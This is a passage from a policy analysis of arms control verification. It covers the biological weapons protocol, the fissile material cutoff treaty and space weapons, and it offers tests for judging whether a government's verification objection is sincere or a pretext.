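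The chairman's text left out most of this, and Ward expected it to fail for that reason. On 4 May 2001 a group including China, Pakistan and Iran called for a return to the old bracketed draft. Russia and China wanted to delete outbreak investigations. Pakistan wanted the right to refuse a challenge on national security grounds. The group worked by consensus, so any of these countries could have blocked a final text. Ward thought Western governments would have had to walk away or accept provisions that damaged the convention.

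Events in July partly contradict him. *United States Rejects Protocol* (Rissanen, 2001) reports that just before Mahley spoke, some fifty countries, nearly all the participants, endorsed the chairman's text as the basis for finishing the talks. Iran, which had resisted the text, said that delegations had been close to agreeing to discuss it thoroughly. Some observers suspected that a few countries had endorsed it only because they knew the United States was about to refuse. Agreeing to negotiate on a text is also much easier than accepting it. Still, an official in Geneva had told Brugger that American silence in the spring made countries such as China reluctant to commit themselves, so their earlier resistance may not show what they would have done if Washington had backed the text.

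Ward's argument is a good reason to refuse a bad final text. It explains less well why the United States acted in July, when it could have named the changes it needed and left Russia or Iran to refuse them. Ward feared that the allies would give way first, but under the consensus rule the United States could have blocked such a compromise at any time. By rejecting the negotiations as well as the text, the United States ended any chance of learning whether the other states would have accepted those changes.

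No inspection system could have satisfied all the objectors. Russia, China and Pakistan wanted weaker investigations. The United States said that even the strongest possible investigations would be useless, though its own delegation had asked for weaker visits. After his speech, Mahley suggested alternatives that included stronger export controls and "codes of ethics" to remind scientists that biological weapons were wrong. A code of ethics is harder to verify than any declaration, so the administration was willing to support unverifiable measures when they did not open American laboratories to visitors. It also continued to support the 1972 convention, which it considered unverifiable.

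Most delegations saw no point in continuing without the United States. They spent the rest of the session on a report of their work but could not finish it because they disagreed over whether it should blame Washington, even indirectly. The Ad Hoc Group has not met since August 2001, although nobody has formally ended its mandate.

### The return of verification, 2022–2026

The convention's members did not agree to discuss verification in a formal working group again until their 2022 review conference. The group they created covers seven subjects, including compliance and verification, and makes decisions by consensus, as the Ad Hoc Group did. It was due to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, but its December session closed without a final report. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) records that Russia's procedural objections then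 reduced the annual meeting of the convention's members to a single day.

President Trump had by then raised hopes of a change in American policy. The United States had resisted verification of the convention for most of 25 years, but on 23 September 2025 he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce it by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) urged governments to use the unexpected political opening instead of analysing the details.

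The United States gave few details. In October it invited other countries to help develop "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools" for enforcing, verifying and implementing the convention (United States 2025), which was broader and vaguer than proposing a verification system. On 15 December it held a lunchtime event in Geneva, led by Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary who accused China of a secret nuclear test two months later. The event's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (United States 2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first topic.

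According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on a specialist blog about chemical and biological weapons, DiNanno said that AI could help countries fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect an attack and screen orders for synthetic DNA, and that it might "possibly support eventual verification measures". He did not mention AI in his last paragraph, where he discussed verification itself. The speakers at the event avoided questions about how AI would be prepared for verification or shown to work, and the United States submitted no working paper on the proposal. The blog's author, who has attended these meetings for 29 years, was sceptical from the start, but the lack of a working paper is on record. CBW Events, which publishes daily reports on the talks, took the presence of such a senior official as a sign of political attention.

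AI could make some of the tools on DiNanno's list more useful by letting analysts compare far more publications, purchases and DNA orders than they can now. It would not remove the difficulties that Lacey described. Software can only examine data that someone has collected, and a government hiding a weapons programme would withhold the important data. A system might find that a laboratory was growing more anthrax than its stated research needed, but people would still have to decide why. Governments would also have to agree on who ran the system and what data it received, which raises the old questions about company secrets and biodefence.

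The working group has made more progress on procedure. At its February 2026 session there was clear consensus that the next review conference, in 2027, should set up a group open to all members to discuss compliance and verification, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The United States wanted to confine verification to Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require their destruction. Others wanted it to cover more of the convention, and some wanted to include Article X, on peaceful cooperation, as the Non-Aligned Movement had in 1994.

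They also disagreed about whether to mention "possible legally-binding measures", which members had already accepted in 2022. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the United States again raised questions about the legal wording in August. It names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected to the draft's general direction in recent sessions. When that session opened, the only working paper was Iran's, on attacks on medical and biological facilities.

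By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed at least provisionally on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, including almost all the passages on what the verification discussions might cover. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identified export controls among the subjects still deeply in dispute. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) quotes Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, as warning that the whole process could implode without an agreement. The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. If it succeeds, the members will have agreed to recommend a new group to discuss verification, without committing to accept any particular measure.

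## Fissile material and space weapons: an answer that changed with the government

In 2001 the Bush administration rejected the biological weapons protocol because it would not catch cheats. Three years later the same administration proposed a treaty, with no international verification, to ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. These are the main fissile materials, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and every nuclear weapon needs at least one of them. Between 1999 and 2009 the US government called such a ban verifiable, then unverifiable, then verifiable again, and each change came under a new president.

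### The mandate of 1995

The UN General Assembly endorsed a production ban by consensus in 1993. The Conference on Disarmament then asked Canada's ambassador, Gerald Shannon, to find terms on which all its members would negotiate. *The Shannon Mandate* (Shannon, 1995) reported agreement on a treaty that would be "non-discriminatory, multilateral and internationally and effectively verifiable". "Non-discriminatory" meant that the same rules would apply to everyone, unlike the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear powers and requires the other members to accept safeguards, the inspections run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

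Delegations could not agree whether the ban should cover material that countries already had, so the mandate let any of them raise the question later. The world held about 1,670 tons of highly enriched uranium in mid-2008, about 99 per cent of it in the five recognised nuclear powers, according to *Factsheet on the Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty (FMCT)* (Reif and Foley, 2009). At the IAEA's figure of 25 kg per bomb, that is enough for more than 60,000 bombs. A ban on new production alone would not cover this uranium.

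The IAEA's staff judged in 1995 that a system much like safeguards could verify a ban. In January 1999 Michael Guhin, a US arms control official, said that routine monitoring of all production plants and new material, along with challenge inspections, would provide "enough building blocks" for effective verification. The Conference had opened negotiations in August 1998, but they lasted only a few weeks and did not resume, because members disagreed about what else the Conference should discuss.

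### The finding of 2004

On 29 July 2004 the US ambassador to the Conference, Jackie Sanders, announced that a policy review had raised "serious concerns" that effective verification was not achievable. In the speech, published as *Effective verification of an FMCT is not achievable* (Sanders 2004), she still called for a legally binding ban. In *Bush Shifts Fissile Material Ban Policy*, Boese (2004) reported that an administration official would not say what "effectively verifiable" meant or why the assessment had changed. Guhin, who had given the opposite assessment in 1999, was by then the State Department's lead official on the subject.

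Sanders gave the main technical argument that October, in *US Approach to the Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty* (Sanders 2004). A country under safeguards has to declare its nuclear material, so inspectors who find undeclared material have found a breach. Under a production ban, the nuclear powers would keep their old stocks and could go on enriching uranium for submarine reactors. Inspectors who found undeclared uranium would still have to show that the country had made it for weapons after the ban began.

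Christopher Ford, then the US special representative for nuclear nonproliferation, added other difficulties in *The United States and the Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty* (2007). He wrote that inspectors would have to look for secret production at nuclear weapons sites without learning how to make the weapons, and follow permitted material through military uses that governments keep secret.

These difficulties were real, but they were not new. The 1995 mandate had concerned production for weapons only, and American submarines already ran on highly enriched uranium when Guhin spoke. The best candidate for new evidence is the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had secretly sold enrichment technology. Sanders mentioned in her July speech that a year earlier the Conference had not known of the network or of Libya's nuclear programme. An official could sincerely have concluded from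 this that enrichment plants were easier to hide than people had thought. But that is also a reason to have inspections. The physicist Frank von Hippel pointed out that month, in the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control Experts Say Ban on Production of Key Nuclear Materials*, that the IAEA can take measurements at places about which national intelligence "can only raise suspicions".

### How much secret production would matter

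The administration also used a demanding standard. The United States' *White Paper on a Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty* (2006) said that effective verification required the ability to determine compliance "with a high level of confidence". Nitze's standard for the INF Treaty was easier to meet because it covered only militarily significant breaches.

After leaving the government, Ford applied Nitze's standard himself and reached a different answer from the one he had defended in office. In *FMCT Verification* (Ford 2009) he wrote that a treaty limited to the eight or so nuclear-armed states might have "a fighting chance" of effective verification. If China had 200 to 300 weapons, he reasoned, secretly making material for another 30 would not entirely upset the strategic balance. At the IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium per bomb, 30 bombs would require secretly producing about 240 kg. *Addressing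 Disparities in a Non-Discriminatory Fissile Material Treaty* (2023), from the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, likewise suggests that existing stocks might justify changing the quantity that inspectors must be able to detect.

Ford thought a worldwide treaty would be much harder to verify, because one or two bombs' worth of material would matter a great deal in a country with no bombs, such as Iran. But the NPT already forbids countries without bombs to make them, and the IAEA already inspects those countries. Ford replied in the Arms Control Association's *Five Plus Three* that weaker inspections under the new treaty might give them an excuse to refuse the stronger ones. This is a good reason to keep the two systems separate, but it does not show that inspections in the nuclear-armed states would fail. The draft treaty that Washington presented in May 2006 needed only the five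 recognised nuclear powers to take effect, a group small enough to meet Ford's later condition.

### A treaty without inspectors

The 2006 draft banned new production of fissile material for weapons for 15 years but allowed production for naval fuel. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Banning Fissile Material Production for Nuclear Weapons* (2006), the draft relied on national technical means alone. The white paper argued that weak inspections could be worse than none by giving governments "a false sense of security". India's ambassador, Jayant Prasad, said that leaving verification out might encourage deliberate breaches and "lead to allegations and counter-allegations", as Boese reported in *U.S. Unveils Draft Fissile Material Treaty*. The long dispute over Soviet test yields supports Prasad's point, since it lasted while the two sides had no agreed way to measure the yields.

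American officials gave other reasons for leaving out inspections. One official told Boese that negotiating them would take years, during which India and Pakistan could keep producing fissile material. A statement issued with the 2004 announcement said that a thorough inspection system could compromise "core national security interests" and would be expensive. The United States did not want inspectors in the plants that made fuel for its submarines.

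The administration wanted a ban and used the verification objection to refuse inspections, not the treaty itself. By its own account, the country had stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964 and plutonium in 1988, so a ban without inspectors would have required it to give up almost nothing. Sanders said that the purpose of the treaty was to create "an observed norm" against production. The biological weapons protocol might have strengthened a norm too, but the administration had refused it. Unlike the 2006 draft, which would have kept foreign visitors out of American nuclear plants, the protocol would have let them into American laboratories.

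A team of US experts explained the finding in Geneva in September 2004. Foreign diplomats said the team had made little progress, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Fissile Material Ban Plan Fizzles* (2004). Ford claimed in 2009 that many delegations had since conceded in private that effective verification was impossible, and that some wanted to pretend otherwise. He was defending a policy he had helped to make. Nobody has named these delegations.

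### Obama's reversal

In April 2009 President Obama called in Prague for a treaty that "verifiably" ended production. On 29 May the Conference agreed to negotiate under the 1995 mandate, and Disarmament Diplomacy credited the new American position with removing one cause of the deadlock. Ford complained in July that the administration had not explained why its predecessor's conclusions were wrong. In December The Foreign Service Journal (2009) reported that the administration believed a verifiable treaty was achievable and was working on "identifying solutions to the technical issues", including verification, so the government had changed its answer before it had those solutions.

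In the same issue of the journal, DeSutter (2009), who had led the State Department's verification bureau under Bush, cited the treaty as an example of a ban that intrusive inspections could not fix. She argued that watching an activity would do little good if officials could not decide whether it was allowed.

Neither government published a technical finding that explains its change of position. But Obama's position needed less proof, because a government can start negotiating without knowing whether it will succeed. Canada's ambassador had said in 2004 that the mandate did not prescribe a result. The Bush administration claimed that no attainable verification system would work, and it wanted the mandate changed before anyone tried to design one.

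Independent experts had made some progress on the design. *Complete Cutoff* (Meerburg and von Hippel, 2009) described work by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of scientists and former officials. The table gives their answers to four of the main problems.

| Problem | Proposed answer | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Old enrichment plants already contain dust from past weapons production | Measure the age of individual particles | Does not work at Indian and Pakistani plants still producing weapons uranium; inspectors would have to monitor the flow instead |
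| A navy could divert submarine fuel to weapons | Fire neutrons into a sealed container to measure the uranium-235 without revealing the fuel's design | Method still experimental; navies might not let inspectors watch the fuel go into a ship |
| Weapons sites could hide new production | Managed access, with instruments that detect only the signs of enrichment or plutonium separation | The Pentagon wanted to exempt all its sites |
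| Operators could divert plutonium from a large separation plant | Compare continuous measurements with a computer model, make surprise visits and clean out the plant every year | A 1 per cent error at a plant handling 8,000 kg a year is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs |

The age measurement works because uranium-234, a small part of enriched uranium, slowly decays into thorium-230. Enrichment removes the thorium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the material was made. Russia stopped making highly enriched uranium in 1987 or 1988, so particles from before a new treaty would be at least two decades old. But a particle of weapons-grade uranium a thousandth of a millimetre across would contain only a few thousand thorium atoms after 20 years, and far fewer if it were new. With plutonium, as Ford pointed out, a laboratory can purify old material again, which hides when the country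 first produced it.

Meerburg and von Hippel concluded that inspectors could verify the treaty about as well as they verify the NPT in countries without nuclear weapons, but did not claim to have solved the naval fuel problem. Their work leaves Ford's doubts about certainty largely unanswered, but it weakens the claim that inspections would achieve little.

### Pakistan's objection

Pakistan joined the consensus of May 2009 and then used procedural manoeuvres to stop the talks from starting. It feared that a ban on new production would leave it permanently behind India, but it did not say that India could cheat without being caught. In 2006 its ambassador, Masood Khan, had said that a treaty must deal with existing stocks because "inequalities should not be frozen and perpetuated".

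A deal between the United States and India made this worse. It opened civilian nuclear trade but left India's breeder reactors, and the plutonium India had separated from ordinary reactor fuel, outside international safeguards. According to Meerburg and von Hippel, whether Pakistan had significantly less material than India depended largely on whether one counted this plutonium. They suggested that India could ease Pakistan's concern by declaring it civilian and letting the IAEA monitor it. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) blamed the deadlock largely on Pakistan and its unhappiness over the deal.

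Inspectors could have helped with that declaration but would not have made the two stockpiles equal. Even after Washington dropped its verification objection, one country could still stop the talks for an openly stated strategic reason. Pakistan's refusal also makes it doubtful that the American position on verification was the main obstacle between 2004 and 2009. During those years, China and Russia insisted that the Conference also discuss weapons in space, and the United States refused.

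### What counts as a weapon in orbit

Washington's first reason for refusing space talks was that there was no arms race in space and therefore no need to discuss one, not that a treaty would be impossible to verify. When it said this in 2006, it was also planning to put experimental missile interceptors in orbit. In February 2008 Russia and China presented a draft treaty, which they revised in 2014. The draft would forbid placing weapons in space and using or threatening force against objects there, and it left verification to a possible later agreement.

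Michael Gleason, a retired US Air Force officer, reviewed the American objections in 2024 for the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit company that advises the US government on space. He cites a 2022 US statement that called the draft "fundamentally flawed" because nobody could define a space weapon or verify compliance. In the same statement, the United States also objected that a country could stockpile weapons on the ground and deploy them quickly.

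Defining a space weapon is a serious problem, because a satellite that can change its orbit can ram another, and a robotic arm built for repairs can also do damage. During talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviets wanted to count the American space shuttle, which had not yet flown, as a weapon because it could manoeuvre, had an arm and could bring objects back to Earth. Photographs taken from the ground would not show what the owner of such a vehicle meant to do with it.

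Missiles on the ground raise the same difficulty. A missile defence interceptor can hit a satellite in low orbit, as the US Navy showed when it destroyed a failed American spy satellite the same month Russia and China presented their draft. The draft did not ban such missiles, although China had used one to destroy its own weather satellite a year earlier. The United States had good reason to object that the treaty would forbid orbiting interceptors, which it was interested in building, while allowing the weapon China had already tested. But that objection was about the treaty's scope, and better monitoring would not have answered it.

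Earlier negotiators had found ways to narrow the problem. In 1978 and 1979 the United States proposed limiting only weapons that observers could recognise as built to attack satellites, and negotiators also discussed forbidding any country's satellite from touching another's or changing its orbit. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had already banned testing and deploying missile defences in space, relying on national technical means for verification, and it remained in force until the United States withdrew in 2002. This makes it hard to accept that every limit on space weapons is inherently unverifiable. But a modern weapon disguised as a small repair satellite could be much harder to recognise than the large interceptors of the 1970s.

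### The reason that was kept private

According to Gleason, the Reagan administration resisted limits on anti-satellite weapons because they might also have restricted the interceptors it wanted for missile defence. It did not want to publicise this reason, so it said that verification was the main obstacle. On this account the objection was a pretext, because no inspection could have satisfied an administration that wanted to keep the weapons. But anti-satellite and missile-defence interceptors were indeed hard to tell apart, and this was part of why the administration found a limit unacceptable.

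Gleason concludes that verification was often blamed when political and strategic obstacles mattered more. He goes too far when he writes that politics, not verification, caused the failures of the Cold War, since he also says that verification problems helped stall the talks of 1978 and 1979, which ended after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. His evidence is strongest for the Reagan years. He takes no position on whether arms control in space is desirable, so he has less reason than a campaigner to play down the technical difficulties.

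He recommends limiting dangerous behaviour, which others can see, before trying to count dangerous objects. The United States had taken such a step in April 2022, when Vice President Kamala Harris announced that it would no longer carry out destructive tests of missiles fired from Earth at satellites. Five months earlier, Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites in such a test, leaving more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. Radars in several countries, some of them privately run, can detect debris on that scale, so nobody needs to enter the tester's territory or decide what counts as a weapon.

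That December, 155 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution calling on others to make the same commitment, while Russia and China voted against it. They could hardly object that cheating would go undetected. They had a fairer complaint about the pledge's scope, since it let countries keep their missiles and test them without hitting anything. The United States also gave up little by making the pledge, because it had shown in 2008 that it could destroy a satellite.

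American interest in orbiting interceptors has since returned. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new missile defence system that would include them. The Russian and Chinese draft would forbid them, so Washington would not accept it even if satellites could be reliably inspected. By the end of 2025 the Conference on Disarmament had not begun negotiations on space weapons, and it had held none on fissile material since the brief talks of 1998.

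## Tests for telling a sincere objection from a pretext

Technical findings did little to settle the dispute over inspecting a fissile material ban. Nancy Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* (1999), which follows the test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton, offers a reason why such disputes last so long. She finds that the dominant US assumptions about verification shaped the domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreement on serious limits. Interests and ideas divided governments internally as well as from each other, so treaties depended on slow coalition-building. In her view, the end of the Cold War changed the setting but did not settle how much verification is enough, or what kind.

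Better seismometers could not answer those questions. In a later article, *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, Gallagher argues that evidence cannot settle a dispute over what foreign leaders intend or what deterrence requires, because people's answers rest on beliefs about how states behave. The prevailing beliefs change over time. In the early 1950s a State Department committee under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer recommended limits on nuclear forces with enough verification to detect major violations, but no more openness than Moscow could tolerate. Senators were still arguing over much the same standard in 1999.

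Gallagher took part in that argument. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nancy W. Gallagher*, she was executive director of a task force on the test ban treaty and worked on recommendations for winning US ratification. She therefore knew the opponents well, but she also had a reason to think badly of their motives.

### What an objector has to believe

A small model with invented numbers can separate the parts of a verification objection. It is only an illustration. Suppose that a state accepts a treaty if

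$$V > pL$$

Here *V* is what the treaty is worth to the state if everyone complies, *p* is the chance that another party cheats undetected, and *L* is what the state would lose if that happened. Suppose *L* is 40. An enthusiast who values the treaty at 10 will accept any *p* below 0.25. A lukewarm official who values it at 2 needs *p* to be below 0.05. An opponent who values it at zero or less will refuse even if *p* is zero. If monitoring leaves *p* at 0.3, all three can say that the treaty is not verifiable enough, but only the opponent is using a pretext, because no improvement in monitoring would change his answer.

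The lukewarm official can look just like the opponent. If the best attainable monitoring only brings *p* down to 0.1, he will refuse everything the negotiators can offer, although he would sign if they could reach 0.05. Someone who values the treaty at 10 but puts the harm from undetected cheating at 200 would also demand 0.05, so the demand does not show that an official cares little for the treaty.

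*p* is not a purely technical number either, because it combines the chance that the other side tries to cheat with the chance that monitors miss it. If monitors would miss half of all violations, someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of cheating will put *p* at 0.05, and someone who thinks the chance is 80 per cent will put it at 0.4. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* reports that supporters of the test ban say both that hiding a test is hard and that a test small enough to hide would not matter, and that opponents deny both. Seismologists can help determine how hard it is to hide a test, but they can hardly help determine whether a small hidden test would matter.

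Inspections may also lower *V* because, as Coe and Vaynman argue, foreign inspectors learn things the host would rather keep secret. Someone can therefore ask for stricter verification and then like the treaty less after seeing what the inspections involve.

Even so, an objector whose answer depends on *p* should behave differently from one who would reject the treaty at any *p*. The first should accept once *p* is low enough, change his position as the evidence about *p* changes, and tolerate a similar risk in other treaties of similar value. He should also want to hear the evidence before he decides, have no other objection that would be enough by itself, and help people who are trying to measure or reduce *p*. The table applies these six tests to the main cases.

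| Objection | Did the objector accept when the other side met the demand? | What moved the position? | Did the same standard apply elsewhere? | Did the decision come before the evidence? | Were other reasons enough? | Did the objector help to reduce the doubt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's arms control advisers, inspection quota, 1963 | Moscow never met it | Better seismology | No; Washington accepted an uninspected ban on tests in space | No | No | Yes |
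| Reagan and Bush administrations, threshold treaty, 1981–1990 | Yes | New government, then Soviet consent | No; they excused a high reading for an American test | Unclear | Only against a complete ban | No; they refused seismic stations |
| Reagan administration, missile inspections, 1987 | Yes, but then asked for less | Soviet consent | No; looser than its earlier demands | Officials differed | For some officials | Yes |
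| Lott and Dole, chemical weapons, 1996–1997 | Yes, after other concessions | Bargaining | Unclear | No | No | Little |
| Kyl and his allies, test ban, 1999 | Nobody could meet it | Nothing | Disputed | Yes | Yes | No; they blocked a delay |
| Bush administration, biological protocol, 2001 | It ruled out any revision | New government | No; it backed unverifiable alternatives | Before the July session | Probably | No; it reported no trial visits |
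| Bush administration, fissile material inspections, 2004 | Nobody tried | New government | No; it proposed a ban without inspectors | Unclear | Probably | No; it wanted verification out of the mandate |

No objector in the table passes every test, not even Kennedy's advisers, who were trying hard to get a treaty. Failing one test is therefore weak evidence of a pretext, and each test can mislead in a different way.

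### Getting what one asked for

The threshold treaty is the clearest case of objectors accepting an agreement once their verification demands were met. The Reagan and Bush administrations asked for measurements at the Soviet test site, Moscow agreed, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously. But the administrations gave up little by accepting it, since it let both countries go on testing. They did not want a complete ban, and Gallagher's dissertation notes that the Reagan administration announced that one was not a US priority even if it could be satisfactorily verified.

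The unanimous vote also hid a disagreement. The Senate's 1990 resolution endorsed both continued weapons testing and negotiations towards a complete ban, which van der Vink and Paine call a paradox. Senators could therefore vote together whether they hoped the treaty would lead to a ban or serve as a substitute for one.

START I and its inspections expired in December 2009, and supporters of New START, the 2010 US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, presented the return of inspections as its main benefit. Every Democrat and independent in the Senate voted for it, but twice as many Republicans voted against it as for it, although its limits fitted the nuclear plans of the previous Republican administration. Gallagher thinks that the opponents partly wanted to block an Obama initiative and had partly come to believe that any legal limit on strategic weapons did harm. Inspections could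 not have addressed either concern. The vote alone does not show that these were the opponents' motives, because a senator may have found the new inspections too weak or feared for missile defence, which the Senate protected in its resolution.

Often nobody meets the objector's demand, so the test has no result. Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections before it was clear whether Kennedy's advisers would have accepted five a year. An objector who backs away after the other side agrees may also be sincere but have learned something new. For example, the officials who scaled back the missile inspections in 1987 had just begun to think about Soviet officers in American factories.

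Lott and Dole fit neither description. They dropped their objection to the chemical weapons treaty in return for conditions that had little to do with detecting violations. A senator in that position wants concessions for his vote, and an objection about verification gives him a respectable reason to ask for them.

### Evidence or elections

The Mil Source's *The CTBT is in danger* (2019) describes Washington as favourable to the test ban treaty under Clinton and Obama and sceptical under George W. Bush and Trump. It appeared amid rumours that John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, wanted to withdraw the US signature. The National Academy's two studies found that monitoring improved throughout those years, so changes in seismology cannot explain why US policy turned against the treaty in 2001 and again under Trump.

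This does not make the sceptical governments insincere. Voters elect a new president partly because he values things differently. A president who values a treaty at 10 can accept a *p* of 0.2 that his predecessor, who valued it at 2, had to refuse, without any new seismic evidence. A change of position becomes suspicious when a government presents a change in what it wants as a discovery about what inspectors can detect, as the Bush administration did with fissile material in 2004. The reversal under Obama was hardly better supported, although his officials were only proposing to negotiate.

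Supporters can fail this test too. All but one of the 45 Democrats voted for the test ban treaty in 1999, three years before the Academy published its first study. If the study had found that Russia could hide a ten-kiloton test, some of them might have changed their minds, but nobody knows how many. George Shultz, whom the new evidence persuaded, is one of the few prominent people on either side whose position visibly changed with the technology.

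### The Moscow Treaty

Critics can easily accuse an objector of accepting another treaty with no better verification, and the George W. Bush administration is an obvious example. In July 2001 it rejected the biological weapons protocol on the grounds that inspectors could not catch cheats. Ten months later Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Moscow Treaty, which had no verification measures of its own. Each country promised to cut its deployed long-range nuclear warheads from about 6,000 to between 1,700 and 2,200 by 31 December 2012. The treaty set no timetable for the cuts, allowed either country to leave on three months' notice and expired on the day the limit took effect.

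The treaty also let both countries keep the warheads they removed. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States planned to hold up to 2,400 of them ready to return to service within weeks, months or at most three years. Secretary of State Colin Powell told Joseph Biden, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, that the treaty "will allow you to have as many warheads as you want".

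Biden asked why the Moscow Treaty contained no verification measures. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, answered in testimony reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *Moving Towards a Post-Arms Control Relationship* (2002) that "there simply isn't any way on earth to verify what Russia is doing" with its warheads. He added that the United States did not need to, because neither side had an interest in evading limits it had already chosen for itself. He also saw no benefit in a new forum for bitter debates over compliance. He contrasted START I, which was 700 pages long and took nine years to negotiate, with the Moscow Treaty, which was three pages long and took six months.

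Rumsfeld plainly admitted that *p* was high, but he also said that the United States would have made the cuts whatever Russia did. If so, a Russian breach would leave Washington no worse off than it would have been without a treaty. *L* is then close to zero, and a government can accept any *p* in return for a small benefit. Powell named one such benefit in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty on Strategic Offensive Reduction* (2002), where he said that the treaty had probably given the United States an opportunity to learn more about Russian forces. He also pointed out that START I inspections would continue until 2009, so the administration could learn more about those forces than Rumsfeld had suggested.

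A government or senator can therefore consistently accept one unverified treaty and refuse another. Opponents of the test ban had a good argument that they were being consistent. The United States had stopped testing in 1992, but they wanted it to be free to resume, and they feared that a ban would prevent this while others tested in secret. On their assumptions, *L* was large for the test ban and small for the Moscow Treaty.

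The reply is much weaker for the biological weapons protocol. The United States had renounced these weapons in 1969 and had no plan to make them again, whatever Russia did. A hidden Russian programme would have been dangerous with or without the protocol, just as extra Russian warheads would have been with or without the Moscow Treaty. A protocol might have lulled governments into false confidence, but so might a treaty that its sponsors presented as proof of friendship. The larger difference was that the Moscow Treaty required nothing Bush had not already decided to do, whereas the protocol would have sent foreign visitors to American laboratories. This does not prove that the technical objection was insincere, but it suggests that the United States objected more to the visits than to the chance of missing a violation.

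Many people took unfamiliar positions in the debate over the Moscow Treaty. Senator John Kerry, who had voted for the test ban, complained of "a nonverifiable destruction process", RFE/RL reported. He feared that terrorists would get hold of Russian material, which is a different danger from a Russian breach. Paine, who had criticised the Reagan administration's verification demands, told the committee to obtain the negotiating record and find the real reason for the lack of verification. His testimony, published by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation, was fairly consistent with his position in the 1980s, when he had wanted seismic stations that that administration refused. Richard Lugar, who had voted against a test ban with a 321-station monitoring network, defended the Moscow Treaty and said that agreements with Russia no longer had to rest on suspicion. The Senate approved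 the treaty in March 2003 with no votes against.

By December 2009, when START I was about to expire, Jon Kyl was pressing hard for verification of Russian forces. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Rummy on Russia's Nuclear Forces and Verification* (2009) quoted Rumsfeld's testimony against him as evidence that some Republicans had once been content without verification. That is a fair point, but a senator who had relied on START I inspections in 2002 had good reason to worry when they were about to end.

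### Deciding early

Kyl had enough promised votes to defeat the test ban treaty before the Senate held its hearings, but this is weaker evidence of a fixed position than it seems. The treaty had been public for three years, and Kyl's colleagues had already read briefing books and met weapons scientists, although Kyl's group had chosen both. Officials and legislators seldom learn much at a hearing that they could not have learned before it. Most supporters had also made up their minds early.

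A better test is whether the objector tries to keep new evidence from arriving before the decision. In October 1999 Kyl, Helms and Smith called the test ban unverifiable but refused a delay that would have let them read the intelligence agencies' new estimate of their ability to monitor it. The senators may have feared that Clinton would use the time to make deals for votes, as he had with the chemical weapons treaty. That fear is reasonable for someone who has already decided to oppose the treaty.

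### Other reasons, and other people's reasons

The most direct test is to ask an objector whether he would sign if detection were perfect. General Vessey wanted new weapons and occasional tests, so he would not have signed. The same test can be applied to more recent remarks. In October 2025 President Trump said that he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" because of other countries' programmes. That reason depends on what those countries are doing, and so on detection. Vice President J.D. Vance said that the arsenal sometimes needs a test to make sure it works, which would be a reason to test even if every other country had stopped. *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2025), by a former Pentagon official who once worked on verification policy, quotes both remarks in defending the president.

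Few objectors answer the question so plainly. Vagueness about the standard can be a sign of pretext, because someone whose decision really depends on *p* ought to have some idea of how low it must be. Krass observed in *Politics of verification* that the Reagan administration had not yet needed to define its position very carefully, since its main complaints were that past agreements were unfair and that Moscow was breaking them. In 2004 a Bush official would not say what "effectively verifiable" meant.

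But a second sufficient reason to object does not make the first one false. Someone can correctly believe that a treaty is hard to monitor and also not want it for other reasons. A pretext misrepresents why a person objects, but its technical claim may still be sound, so the other side has to answer it. Motives can also add up. If a senator would value a test ban at 10, but his worries about the reliability of American warheads reduce that value by 8, he needs *p* to be below 0.05 instead of 0.25. When *p* is between those two thresholds, neither worry alone would make him oppose the treaty, but the two together would, and he is sincere about both.

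Groups are even harder to judge than individuals. Suppose that 34 of the 51 senators who voted no in 1999 would have refused the test ban at any *p*, and that the other 17 would have accepted it with better monitoring. A perfect network would then have raised the vote from 48 to 65, two short of the 67 needed. Better monitoring could not have met the Senate's objection, even though it would have persuaded a third of the objectors. The real numbers are unknown. Gallagher writes that some Republicans would have supported the same treaty from a Republican president, and that others privately wanted the United States to be free to test. For the first group, the treaty's value depended on who had negotiated it, which better monitoring could not change.

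Officials inside one government can make the same demand for opposite reasons. In Gallagher's account, Perle and Weinberger wanted the Reagan administration to negotiate only for public relations, and they were confident that Soviet leaders would never accept inspectors. Reagan hoped that those leaders would fear falling behind in the arms race more than they disliked inspections. All three wanted to demand on-site inspections, so nobody could have identified the motive by reading the American proposal. The tests therefore work better on named people than on "the administration" or "the Senate".

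### Help and hindrance

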